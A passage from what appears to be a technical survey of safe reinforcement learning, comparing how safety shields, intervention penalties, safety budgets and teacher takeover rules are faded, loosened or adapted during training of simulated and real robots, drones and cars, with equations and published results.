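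A real humanoid robot then ran policies trained with both the filter and the reward term, but with the filter removed. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without either could not do. The behaviour can therefore transfer to hardware, but these trials did not test whether the reward term alone would have been enough.

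### Limiting how much help the agent may use

The right penalty depends on how much loss an intervention prevents, which the designer rarely knows and which changes as the agent improves. The designer can instead set a limit on interventions and let the algorithm adjust the penalty. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* for a simulated car protected by a "guardian".

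The guardian consists of an expert driving policy and a switch. The switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose each action the agent proposes. If this probability is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the agent's action. Otherwise the expert takes over, and the agent also learns from the expert's actions.

Peng and colleagues give a bound on the danger during training:

$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\Big).$$

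$\hat V$ is the expected number of failures, with later ones discounted, and ε is the highest chance that the expert acts unsafely in any one step. $K'_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the switch accepts in any state. The first term in the brackets covers the expert's own mistakes. The second covers unsafe actions that the switch accepts, which are rare because the switch accepts only actions that the expert is fairly likely to choose, and the expert seldom chooses unsafe ones. The third covers accepted actions that lead to trouble later.

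The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and $K'_\eta$ = 1, it is 120 times the corresponding bound for the expert driving alone. The proof assumes that the agent's probability of choosing an action never exceeds 1. This holds when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, but the probability density of a continuous steering angle can exceed 1, so the proof does not fully cover the driving task. The bound also applies only while the guardian is present.

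To reduce reliance on the guardian, Peng and colleagues require the expected number of interventions in an episode, again discounted, to stay below a limit *C*. They enforce this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price for each intervention:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t-C\Big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\hat c_t$ is 1 when the expert takes over and 0 otherwise. If the agent uses more help than the limit allows, λ rises and interventions are penalized more heavily. If it uses less, λ falls.

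At the cliff where a rescue saves 2, λ would rise until it passed 2 and the agent stopped stepping off. λ would then fall until stepping off was worthwhile again, and the cycle would repeat. Peng and colleagues found similar instability in training and reduced it with a PID controller, a standard engineering method that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

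The agent trained on 100 road scenes for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, and was tested without its guardian on 50 new scenes.

| Training | Trips completed alone |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85% |
| No limit on interventions | 0% |
| Limit, but no PID controller | 67% |
| Limit, but no driving reward | 79% |

The expert itself completed 86%. Without a limit, the agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, because the expert would then take over and the agent would receive the reward for the expert's driving. When the agent drove alone, it left the road every time. An agent that received no driving reward and learned only from interventions and the expert's demonstrations completed most trips. Avoiding interventions was nearly enough to teach driving here because the switch rejected whatever the expert was unlikely to do, including failing to make progress.

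However, completing a trip did not mean driving safely. The full method averaged 0.56 collisions per test trip, compared with 1.26 for the expert. It also trained with a limit of 20 interventions per episode, and with any limit above zero, the agent can remain somewhat dependent on interventions. Turchetta and colleagues' curriculum method sets a similar limit on rescues.

### When the charge is too high

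A high penalty can make an agent avoid places it needs to go. Suppose the cliff supervisor moves the agent only one square but is overcautious and intervenes on one in ten safe walks past the edge. If the cliff path takes three steps, its average value is −3 − 0.1*c*, where *c* is the penalty. If a path inland takes six steps, the agent switches to it once the penalty exceeds 30. A penalty of 100 would lower the average value of the safe cliff path to −13.

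In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured the effects of low and high penalties. They trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight, using a filter that also ensured each episode began from a safe position. The penalty was a weight α times the square of the correction. The return measured how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250.

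| Charge weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The best weight depends on whether the filter will stay on. With the filter on, a weight of 1 gave the highest return, but the policy barely functioned without it. A weight of 10 lowered the supervised return by about 3 points, and the policy's average return was the same without the filter, although those results varied widely. At a weight of 100, the return was about 5% below the best supervised return. The policy also changed its motor commands much less abruptly, which is consistent with more cautious flying.

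The drop in return in simulation is smaller than the spread of results (about 14 points in each condition), but flights with a real drone support it. In those flights, raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the average return from 316.1 to 305.5, out of a maximum of 375. The standard deviation between flights was less than 1.5 in both cases.

Without the filter, every policy broke the safety limits, though higher penalties led to fewer violations. The task encouraged violations because the figure-eight extended slightly beyond the area where the drone was allowed to fly. The squared penalty may also have contributed, since it is very small for small overshoots. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter.

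Other experiments showed the same trade-off. In Wagener and colleagues' tests, larger penalties made the policy safer when it ran without its supervisor but lowered its return. Markgraf and colleagues found that the best penalty varied between tasks and was low where safety conflicted with the goal. Too large a penalty might also explain why Gadipudi and colleagues' robots never reached their goals when trained with CBF-RL, although the robots' local sensing may have been the real obstacle.

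*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands with a human ready to take over, limits the total penalty for takeovers in each episode. It penalizes the steps just before a takeover, and the last step most heavily, because the mistake may have begun before the human reacted. Only the first few takeovers in an episode count, so that the penalties do not overwhelm the robot's infrequent rewards. The drawback is that later takeovers are not penalized, so only a separate penalty for failing the task discourages the robot from needing more help.

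## Fading or loosening a shield on a fixed schedule

A penalty lowers the value of an unsafe action without letting the agent take it. A designer can also let some unsafe actions through, so that the agent experiences their consequences while still mostly protected. With a fixed schedule, the designer decides in advance how much to let through at each point in training, regardless of the agent's safety record.

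Over time, a schedule can fade a shield, so that it checks fewer of the agent's actions, or loosen it, so that it still checks every action but allows riskier ones. At the same overall failure rate, the two methods expose the agent to different dangers.

### How quickly protection disappears as a shield fades

Suppose a shield checks each action with probability *p*, and the designer lowers *p* from 1 to 0 during training. If the agent proposes *n* unsafe actions in an episode, the chance that at least one gets through is

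$$1-p^{\,n}.$$

If the agent proposes five unsafe actions in an episode and the shield blocks each one independently with probability *p* = 0.9, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%.

The designer can instead decide once per episode whether the shield is on. At *p* = 0.9, one episode in ten has no protection, however many unsafe actions the agent proposes.

| *p* | Faded per step, five unsafe proposals | Faded per step, one unsafe proposal | Faded per episode |
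|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a single unsafe action causes a failure and ends the episode, fading per step produces about four times as many failures as fading per episode at *p* = 0.9. With per-step fading, the designer would have to keep *p* at 0.979 to lower the failure rate to 10%.

Per-step and per-episode fading also give the agent different experience. With per-step fading, the shield will probably be back one step after a mistake and can steer the agent back to safety. This limits the harm from mistakes that leave time to recover, but the agent gets little practice at recovering. With per-episode fading, an unprotected agent has to deal with all the consequences of its mistake, as it will after the shield is gone.

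A fixed schedule does not account for how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, and without knowing that rate, a designer can infer little about danger from *p*. To keep the chance of exposure at or below 1% per episode, *p* must be at least 0.998 if the agent makes five unsafe proposals per episode, but only 0.9 if it makes one every ten episodes.

Fading also prevents few failures if the agent learns nothing from it. Suppose *p* falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes while the agent keeps making five unsafe proposals in each. At least one proposal gets through in about 833 episodes with per-step fading and 500 with per-episode fading, compared with all 1,000 after the shield is removed suddenly. Fading is worthwhile mainly if early failures teach the agent to avoid later ones.

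### A fading shield in six gridworlds

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) compared fading out a shield to removing it suddenly. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. The work also appeared at a conference in 2023 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

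The experiments used six small gridworlds:

- **Refuel:** a rover crosses the grid without running out of energy.
- **Evade:** the agent reaches a door while a faster robot pursues it.
- **Avoid:** the agent gets past patrolling robots.
- **Intercept:** the agent catches a robot before it escapes.
- **Rocks:** the agent collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones.
- **Obstacle:** the agent crosses a field of traps without knowing exactly where it is.

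Because the agent's position may be uncertain, the shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid all bad states and reach the goal with probability one. Calculating the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The calculation took less than three minutes for each gridworld.

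Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to high returns. In two of the four conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. It was then either removed at once or applied with probability *p*, which fell from 1 to 0. Carr and colleagues counted at most one violation per episode and averaged the counts over the six gridworlds.

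| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Smooth switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Agents trained without a shield broke the safety rule in 63% of training episodes. Agents that lost the shield suddenly broke it in 47% of their 4,000 unprotected episodes. Agents with a fading shield broke it only 27 times and earned about as much reward as agents with a permanent shield. Agents that lost the shield suddenly earned less than either of these groups, but more than agents trained without a shield.

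Even when the shield was removed suddenly, Carr and colleagues' agents were safer than agents trained without one. In Könighofer and colleagues' experiment, however, snakes trained with a shield did worse without it than snakes trained unshielded. One difference is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed, while the snakes' policies were frozen.

Rewards in the gridworlds were also so rare that unshielded agents struggled to find the goal. In Evade, an agent choosing random actions reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In Obstacle, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with a shield it reached the goal after about 47. Carr and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to this early experience of reward.

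### How far the result depends on the decay rate

The count of 27 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the shield took to fade. Carr and colleagues write only that they reduced *p* "by learning rate α" until it reached 0. The learning rate for REINFORCE was 0.03, but they do not say how often they applied the reduction, or whether the shield switched on and off by step or by episode.

If they subtracted 0.03 at every time step, the fade would have ended within one episode, which is effectively a sudden removal. Slower fades lead to very different conclusions.

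| Possible reduction in *p* | *p* reaches 0 at about | Fully unprotected episodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 after each episode | Episode 1,034 | 3,966 |
| 0.03 after every 100 episodes | Episode 4,400 | 600 |
| 3% of its current value after every 100 episodes | Never (*p* ends near 0.3) | 0 |

In the fastest case, the agents broke the rule in at most 0.7% of their unprotected episodes. Only 34 episodes of fading would then have cut the violation rate from 47% to below 1%, which would be a remarkable effect. In the middle case, the rate in fully unprotected episodes could have been as high as 4.5%. In the slowest case, the agents never acted entirely alone during training, so the result would be weak evidence of whether they could.

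Carr and colleagues do not give the number of episodes behind the counts in the "after learning" column, or the value of *p* at the time. If there were 5,000 episodes, as in training, the agents with a fading shield failed in 0.1% of them. The permanently shielded agents' count of zero presumably comes from runs with the shield on, so the column does not necessarily measure performance without a shield. Unless *p* had reached 0, the five violations are not strong evidence that the agents with a fading shield had learned to act safely without it.

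Even so, slow fading alone probably cannot explain the low count. As a rough guide, if the agents had broken the rule in 47% of unprotected episodes throughout, as they did after the sudden cut, lowering *p* to 0 over 3,400 episodes would have led to more than 1,000 violations. To get only 27 at that rate, *p* would have had to average almost 0.99 over the last 4,000 episodes, so unless the fade was extremely slow, it changed how the agents behaved.

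It is less clear why an agent would learn more from 27 violations than from 1,867. One possibility is that most episodes during a fade still end at the goal, so the algorithm can easily distinguish failures from successes. After a sudden cut, failures are so common that the agent may lose much of the reward that was guiding it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

An explicit penalty could also explain part of the advantage of the agents with a fading shield, if the other agents did not receive it. The 2022 version describes an immediate negative reward whenever the agent takes an action the shield would forbid, with the penalty reduced over time. The 2023 version instead describes negative rewards that the agent can incur when the shield is off.

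The published counts also cover only one learning algorithm and include no measure of variation between runs. Carr and colleagues say that removing the shield smoothly greatly reduces violations compared with training without one, but does not prevent them all.

### A gradual exit compared with a hard stop

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) also compares gradual and sudden removal, but of a teacher rather than a shield. The agents trained to defend a simulated computer network, and their teacher was another agent that had trained for 100 episodes. Each method had ten runs of 500 episodes.

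The method closest to shielding was action masking, which multiplies the probability of each action by a number *c* unless the teacher recommends that action. At *c* = 0, the agent can only follow the teacher, and at *c* = 1, the teacher has no influence. One version kept *c* at 0 for four training intervals, about 32 episodes, and then removed the mask. Another raised *c* by 0.25 after each interval, so the teacher's influence ended at about the same time.

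Performance started high with masking but fell noticeably during the transition. Tholl and colleagues judged that the gradual version offered the best balance. Its reward started at about 50, fell to about 40, and then recovered. Restricting the agent to a group of actions involving the recommended computer, rather than a single action, lowered the starting reward but also made the drop smaller.

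Equal steps in *c* do not produce an equal handover. If the agent's own policy gives the recommended action a probability *q*, then after masking and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, that action has probability

$$\frac{q}{q+c(1-q)}.$$

| *c* | Recommended action, if *q* = 10% | Recommended action, if *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 89% |
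| 0.75 | 13% | 84% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% |

An agent that has not yet learned to agree with the teacher loses most of the help in the first step, so a schedule that looks gradual to the designer may be abrupt for the agent. The whole change is small for an agent that already agrees with the teacher.

Another method added a term to the agent's training loss that rewarded agreement with the teacher, without overriding the agent's actions. Gradual and sudden removal of the teacher worked about equally well. Both groups reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, compared with episode 110 for an agent trained without help. This is likely because the agent was already choosing its own actions, so removing the teacher did not immediately change its behaviour. A mask, like a shield, directly changes which actions the agent takes, so removing it exposes anything the agent's policy has not learned.

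When the teacher only added to the reward, the method did no better than ordinary training, so it made no difference whether the teacher was removed gradually or suddenly. Because the study measured reward and not violations, it supports removing the teacher gradually for better performance but cannot confirm Carr and colleagues' safety result.

### Raising the risk threshold

A fading shield sometimes allows even the most dangerous actions. Loosening a shield avoids this because, as the risk threshold δ rises, the shield still blocks every action whose risk exceeds δ.

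Carr and colleagues' shield allowed no risk, and this caution had drawbacks, as it did for Koenighofer and colleagues' drone. In Evade, the shield blocked moves with only a very low probability of a collision. In Refuel, when episodes were very short, unshielded agents often reached the goal by risking an empty battery, while shielded agents never reached it in time.

A threshold usually applies to one decision at a time, so risk can add up. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) note that their shield does not account for the risk an agent has already taken. If an agent takes five independent risks of 5% in one episode, its chance of at least one failure is 23%. An agent that proposes five certainly fatal actions under a shield that checks 95% of actions has the same chance of failure.

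A loosened shield lets the agent experience mildly risky actions but never fatal ones, while a fading shield occasionally lets it experience fatal ones, so the agent learns different things from each.

In the earlier cliff example, stepping off the edge is certain to cause a fall, so the shield blocks "off" at every threshold δ below 1. The designer could raise δ from 0 to 0.99 over thousands of episodes without the agent learning anything about the edge. The last increase would then remove its protection all at once. A neural network might generalize from moderately risky actions to fatal ones, but the schedule includes no test of whether it has. A designer who plans to remove the shield completely may therefore need to loosen it first and then fade what remains, or penalize the agent for proposing actions that are still blocked.

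A designer can also loosen a shield by reducing how far ahead it looks. Brorholt and colleagues varied this distance across separate training runs, with 100 runs per setting. In their "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed danger. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash. The percentages are the final policy's probability of an unsafe episode.

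| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the gravity environment, reward and danger both rose steadily as the shield's lookahead shrank. In the crossroads environment, nothing changed between 200 and 100 steps, but the share of unsafe episodes jumped from zero to 40% between 100 and 75. A designer who reduced the lookahead gradually would have had no warning before the jump. The runs used fixed settings rather than a schedule, but they show that a small change to a shield can have a large effect on safety.

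### Safety budgets that start small

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer can loosen a limit even when no shield blocks the agent's actions. The limit is a safety budget, *d*, the total safety cost the agent may incur in an episode. Simmer, a method from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts with a small budget and raises it to the intended one.

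The schedule therefore starts strict and loosens until it reaches the limit the designer wanted from the beginning. In tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Sootla and colleagues had observed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. They suggest that the agent quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions and can then explore more freely.

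The agent also receives its remaining budget, *z*, as part of its observation. Without discounting, the rule is

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\ell_t,$$

where ℓ is the safety cost of the latest step. The agent keeps to its budget if *z* is still at least zero when the episode ends. This information can be essential. For example, if a robot can cross a hazardous area by two routes that meet in the middle, the safe way to continue depends on how much of its budget it has already used.

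It also makes changes to the schedule easier to learn. An agent trained with a budget of 10 has practised acting with between 0 and 10 units left. When the budget rises to 15, the agent starts from unfamiliar values of *z*, but what it learned about having 10 units left remains valid. A fading shield lacks this advantage unless the agent can observe *p*, because the same action in what looks to the agent like the same state starts to have different consequences.

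Sootla and colleagues tested the schedule on Safety Gym by adding it to a method that uses a PID controller to adjust the weight on safety costs, much as Peng and colleagues did for interventions. The agents earned similar returns with and without the schedule but generally incurred lower safety costs with it. Training with the schedule required more data because the agent in effect learned a series of policies.

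In simpler tasks with a limit on average cost, showing the agent its remaining budget was enough to keep violations low, and scheduling added little. For stricter limits that apply to every episode, Sootla and colleagues also tested schedules that can lower the budget again when costs are too high. These schedules reduced violations on a simulated pendulum, but an initial burst of violations remained. Without a shield or a model, the agent has to encounter danger to learn about it. The results support starting with a strict limit, but they do not show what would happen if the designer removed the limit.

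### Starting without a shield and tightening

All these schedules depend on the designer knowing from the start what is dangerous. If a shield has to learn this from the agent's experience, it can make sense to do the opposite and strengthen the shield over time. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) presents a method of this kind called latent shielding.

The agent learns a model of its environment that also predicts which states are unsafe. Before each action, the shield uses this model to simulate several possible futures. If the share of these futures containing a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield looks for another action. An untrained model may label every state unsafe, and the shield would then prevent the exploration needed to correct the error.

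He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield in stages. In a gridworld where the agent had to reach targets and avoid unsafe squares, the schedule was as follows:

- no shield for the first 10 episodes;
- a shield in every third episode until episode 20;
- a shield in every second episode until episode 30;
- a shield in every episode after that.

The risk threshold also fell from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, so the schedule made the shield more frequent and stricter. About 22 of the first 30 episodes had no protection.

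On a fixed version of the grid, agents with latent shielding averaged 0.30 violations per test episode, compared with 2.25 for unshielded agents. During training, the shielded agents had 1,262 violations and the unshielded agents had 2,306. A different shield that could look ahead in the real simulator prevented every violation in training and testing, but its agents earned less reward (12,468, compared with 15,067 for latent shielding).

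These results are for the whole method, with the shield still on during testing. To test the schedule separately, He and colleagues compared the first 100 training episodes with and without it, using five agents in each group. The agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward. The comparison did not cover safety violations, so it is unclear whether the better exploration justified the extra danger.

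Whether to loosen or tighten a shield during training depends largely on how good the shield is at the start. If the designer has a reliable model, starting with full protection avoids early failures and, in tasks like Carr and colleagues', helps the agent find the goal. If the shield must learn from data, it cannot protect the agent reliably at first, and enforcing its mistakes may keep the shield from improving. Tightening also produces an agent that acts with a shield, so a designer who wants the agent to act alone would still have to withdraw the shield afterwards.

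### Letting exploratory actions past the shield

Brorholt and colleagues start with a cautious shield but let some of the agent's actions bypass it. Their method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

The estimates are ranges. For example, an action might have an estimated 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state. If the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield blocks actions that the agent has hardly tried as well as dangerous ones, and the agent cannot learn whether an action is dangerous while it is blocked.

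To get around this, 5% of the time the agent chooses at random from all available actions, including those the shield forbids. In a 100-step episode, it chooses about five actions without the shield, though many of them may be safe. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with choosing random actions only from those the shield allowed.

Unshielded exploration helped the agent find more rewarding routes in two of the five tasks, gravity and "antlion" (in which an ant must get around a predator). In some of the others it had no significant effect on reward, because the first route the shield allowed was already good enough. A small amount of unshielded experience can therefore correct an overcautious shield, but the gain depends on whether a better route exists. The rate of unshielded exploration stayed at 5%, so the shield was not gradually withdrawn.

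In three of the five tasks, the agent's reward dropped after shield updates during training because the updates in effect changed its environment. The reward recovered as the agent adapted. In antlion, updating the shield every 250 episodes left the final policy with an average reward of −10.74 and a 9.7% chance of an unsafe episode. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the average reward was 6.06 and the chance of an unsafe episode was 4.0%.

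Frequent updates were sometimes safer. In gravity, updating every 250 episodes led to no unsafe episodes, compared with 8.2% when updating every 2,000 episodes, but the reward was much lower. Updating more often also changes the data available for each new shield, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptation time. Still, it suggests that splitting a schedule into many small changes does not necessarily make it gentler if the agent has too little time to adjust to each one.

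### When the reward favours the unsafe action

No schedule can make an agent prefer safety if the unsafe choice earns more reward. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents without a shield and penalized them for violations. In the crossroads environment, these agents still learned to take the dangerous road. Their episodes were unsafe 40.1% of the time there and 99.2% of the time in the gravity environment. The frequent rewards for risky behaviour outweighed the penalties in the agents' value estimates.

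Carr and colleagues found a similar conflict in Obstacle, even with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. At one point, the agent did not know which of several squares it occupied. Moving south could cause a collision from one of them but was useful from the others. The learning algorithm estimated the value of moving south at 784, compared with 733 for the next best move. An unshielded agent with these estimates would move south and sometimes crash.

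In such a task, fading the shield gives the agent accurate experience of the danger, but the agent may still choose the dangerous action. If it keeps learning after the shield is gone, it can also abandon safe behaviour it learned under the shield. The designer would have to either keep the shield or raise the penalty until the safe action is worth more, as with interventions that rescue the agent too generously.

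## Letting the agent's safety record decide when the teacher steps back

A feedback rule, unlike a fixed schedule, adjusts the supervisor according to how the agent is doing during training. Most of these rules apply to a teacher that can take control from a student. Some rely on the intervention rate, which also falls when the rule makes the trigger for intervention less strict, so they can withdraw the teacher even when the student has learned nothing.

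### What makes the teacher take over

With the simplest trigger, which Peng and colleagues' driving guardian uses, the teacher takes over when the student's action differs from its own. The teacher can therefore override a student that finds a better way to drive as often as one that drives badly.

The value-based trigger of Xue and colleagues, part of a method called TS2C, avoids this. The teacher takes over in state *s* if

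$$V^{T}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[Q^{T}(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon .$$

$V^T$ and $Q^T$ are values under the teacher's policy, so $Q^T(s,a)$ is the expected return if the teacher drives after the student's action *a*. In the driving experiments, ε was 1.2. Suppose the teacher alone would earn 100. If the student starts to overtake and the estimate drops to 99.5, the student keeps control, but if it steers towards the verge and the estimate drops to 95, the teacher takes over. These estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the researchers trained ten networks to make them, and the teacher also takes over when the networks' estimates differ too much.

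An action can pass this test because the teacher could recover from it, even if the student could not. The student's next action has to pass the same test, so a whole run without takeovers is much better evidence of skill than one accepted action.

With a cost-based trigger, the teacher intervenes only after the student has incurred a safety cost. This needs no value estimates and doesn't assume that the teacher is good at the task. It suits hazards that give some warning, such as following another car too closely, but it would be useless at a cliff edge.

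### How the trigger affects the intervention rate

Xue and colleagues trained students on 100 simulated road scenes and tested them on 50 new ones, using teachers of high, medium and low ability. The intervention rate dropped quickly with the value-based trigger once the student began driving, but stayed high with Peng and colleagues' action-based trigger because the teacher stepped in whenever the student drove differently from the teacher.

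The low rate was partly a design choice, because Xue and colleagues set their thresholds to keep average interventions below 5% and subtracted 1 from the reward for the step before each takeover. The students' results are more informative. With the value-based trigger, students reached about the same performance within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had, and they outperformed the weaker teachers. Students under the action-based trigger did much worse with a medium- or low-performing teacher. Xue and colleagues' own method also performed poorly when they gave it an action-based trigger, so the trigger itself affected performance.

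Action-based triggers did better in one simple task, balancing a pendulum, where the student chooses only one number. Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's action in this task is already near-optimal. They also found that an action-based trigger fires more often when the teacher's behaviour is less random, because fewer of the student's actions then resemble what the teacher might do. The intervention rate therefore depends partly on the teacher as well as the student.

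The theory also favours comparing values. Let *J* be a policy's expected return, π_b the mixture of teacher and student that drives during training, and β the intervention rate, weighted towards states where the two disagree. The value-based trigger guarantees

$$J(\pi_b)\ \ge\ J(\pi_T)-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Under the value-based bound, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, the mixture's return can fall at most 120 below the teacher's, even if the student does all the driving. The corresponding bound for an action-based trigger divides by (1 − γ)² instead of 1 − γ, so the multiplier is 10,000 rather than 100. Unlike the value-based bound, it also limits how far the mixture's return can exceed the teacher's.

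Another of their results links the mixture to the student alone:

$$|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_S)|\ \le\ \frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_T-\pi_S\|_1 ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. As β falls, the guarantee for training gets weaker, but performance in training says more about how the student will do alone. If β reaches zero, the student is the mixture, so its return without the teacher is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the teacher's. A fixed value-based trigger that never fires is therefore real evidence of competence, provided the value estimates are accurate. If a rule keeps raising ε until the trigger stops firing, the guarantee weakens with each increase.

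To cover safety as well as return, Xue and colleagues subtract η times the safety cost from the reward before comparing values. The mixture's expected cost can then exceed the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_T)}{\eta}.$$

The second term lets a student that earns more reward take more risks. With η = 10, an extra 50 in return permits 5 more units of cost, where one crash is one unit. The first term can add 12 more units if ε is still 1.2.

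### A guide that knows nothing about the task

A skilled teacher can make a student dependent by collecting rewards on the student's behalf. The teacher in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) can't do this because it has never learned the task. The method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), is unrelated to CBF-RL, whose first author is also named Yang.

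The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. It receives safety costs and a small reward for moving around, but no information about the goal. It learns to move without hitting things, so the same guide can protect students learning many tasks. If the real task has the same safety dynamics and an equal or looser safety limit, a guide that is safe in training is also safe there, but this guarantee no longer holds if the hazards change.

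The guide influences the student in two ways. It can take control, and it also changes the student's reward:

$$r'=r+\beta_c\,\log\pi_G(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_G(a\mid s)$ is how likely the guide is to choose the student's action, and $\beta_c$ is a Lagrange multiplier, like Peng and colleagues' penalty on interventions but tied to a limit on safety cost. It pulls an unsafe student towards the guide's behaviour and lets a safe one concentrate on the task, and the pull returns if the student becomes unsafe again.

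The researchers compared a feedback rule for takeovers with a fixed schedule. Under the feedback rule, the student begins every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it after the first unsafe step. Under the schedule, the guide's probability of acting falls steadily, whatever the student does. The schedule mostly switches between guide and student at each step early in training, and mostly once per episode later.

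The tests used three simulated navigation tasks. The average number of unsafe steps per episode had to stay below 5, 8 or 25, depending on the task. After each stage of training, the researchers ran the student for 100 episodes without the guide. Over ten training runs per task, the feedback rule was the only method that produced a safe student with near-optimal returns in all three tasks. It also kept training within the limits, which the fixed schedule did not do in the harder tasks.

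This favours feedback over a fixed schedule, but the two methods also gave the students different training data. The guide did most of the early driving under the schedule, so the student had little data about its own behaviour. Under the feedback rule, the student started every episode and generated 75% of the training data itself.

Peng and colleagues' method was also safe during training, but its student was not safe without the teacher. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues tested the method without its limit on interventions, which had proved essential in the original driving tests.

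In the simplest task, the researchers also tested parts of SaGui separately. When the student learned only from the guide's driving, training was safe but the student never learned a safe, effective policy. When it learned only from its own driving, it broke the limit early on but ended up about as safe as with the full method. In that task, the takeovers therefore mainly made training safer. *DTDD* (2026) reports a similar problem in language-model agents, where too many takeovers can replace the student's own practice.

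### SRATRL: a threshold that moves

SaGui's takeover rule stays the same throughout training, so any unsafe step brings the guide back. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, published in June 2026, adds a threshold that changes with the student's safety record. Its method, SRATRL, trains a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. The car can turn left or right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The teacher learned in a simpler highway environment that rewarded it only for moving.

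The safety cost depends on the time gap to nearby vehicles. If *d* is the distance in metres and *v* the car's speed in metres a second, the cost is

$$c=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{1.2\,v}\Big).$$

At 20 metres a second, the cost is 0 at a distance of 24 metres or more, 0.25 at 18 metres, and 0.5 at 12 metres. The cost never exceeds 1.

As in SaGui, the student starts each episode and the teacher finishes it after a takeover, but here the teacher takes over only when the cost exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 0.25, for example, the teacher takes over if the student gets closer than 18 metres at that speed. Raising τ to 0.5 lets the student get as close as 12 metres.

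After every 4,000 steps, called an epoch, the rule updates the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\tau+\kappa\,(r^{*}-\hat r),$$

and keeps the result between zero and a maximum. Here $\hat r$ is the recent intervention rate, averaged over several epochs, $r^*$ is a target rate, and the step size κ is 0.5. Suppose the target is 10%. If the teacher has recently driven 30% of the time, the threshold changes by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.10, so supervision becomes stricter. If the teacher has driven 4% of the time, the change is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = +0.03, and the student gets more freedom.

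The target also limits how quickly the teacher can step back, because the intervention rate can't fall below zero. The researchers tested four targets in training runs of 125 epochs.

| Target rate | Largest increase in τ per epoch | Largest decrease | Fewest epochs for τ to go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.475 | 40 |
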